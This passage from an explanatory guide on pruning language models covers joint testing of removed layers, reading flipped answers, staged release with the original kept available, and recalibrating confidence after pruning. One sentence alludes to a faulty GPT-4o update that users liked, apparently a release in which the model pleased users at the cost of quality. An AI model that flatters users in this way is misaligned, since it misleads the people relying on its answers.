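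6. Test the removed components together. Adding up the damage from single deletions is unreliable, as the exhaustive tests of layer combinations showed, so the developer has to measure the whole cut with any repair in place. The same applies when pruning and quantization are combined. On the benchmark questions, deleting six of Laya's layers changed 9.1% of the choices and 8-bit rounding changed 3.4%, while the two together changed 10.6%, less than the sum. If the full cut causes a loss, the developer can restore groups of components and retest to find a better set. The evidence for joint testing is strong for layers and experts.

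7. Read the worst disagreements. This step can include thousands of texts without correct answers, and it may uncover abilities that were missing from the original list. Flips where the original was confident deserve attention first. If its two leading tokens are separated by a probability gap of $\delta$, only a total variation of at least $\delta/2$ at that position can reverse them. A flip from a token with 90% against a runner-up with 5% therefore requires a total variation of at least 0.425, which is much more than a slight disturbance. That limit is a theorem, and Felicio confirmed it at all 2.76 million flips checked. It is a judgement that reading such cases is a good use of someone's time. Reviewers should also read answers on which both models agree, because a shared answer may still be wrong.

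8. Release the pruned model gradually and keep the original available. The developer can first run both models on a small share of real requests while users see only the original's answers. After that, the pruned model can answer a growing share of requests, with limits on losses that trigger a return to the original. This step rests on engineering practice rather than on controlled studies, and it isn't sufficient alone. Anthropic had used staged releases before the faults of 2025, and the users who tried the faulty GPT-4o update liked it. A small release also contains few rare requests. But if the original is still running, a developer who discovers a loss can send those requests back to it the same day.

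A developer could also send requests to the original model whenever the pruned one is unsure, but this requires a separate check that the pruned model's confidence matches its accuracy. After Khan and Tiwari deleted six layers from Laya, the average gap between its stated confidence and its actual accuracy on familiar questions rose from 5.9% to 39.2%, although it still made almost all the same choices. Rescaling its probabilities with a single temperature, fitted without labels, reduced the gap to 3.6%. After rescaling, the gap was still 7.1% on questions with an unfamiliar set of options, so a confidence threshold chosen on familiar requests may not suit new ones.
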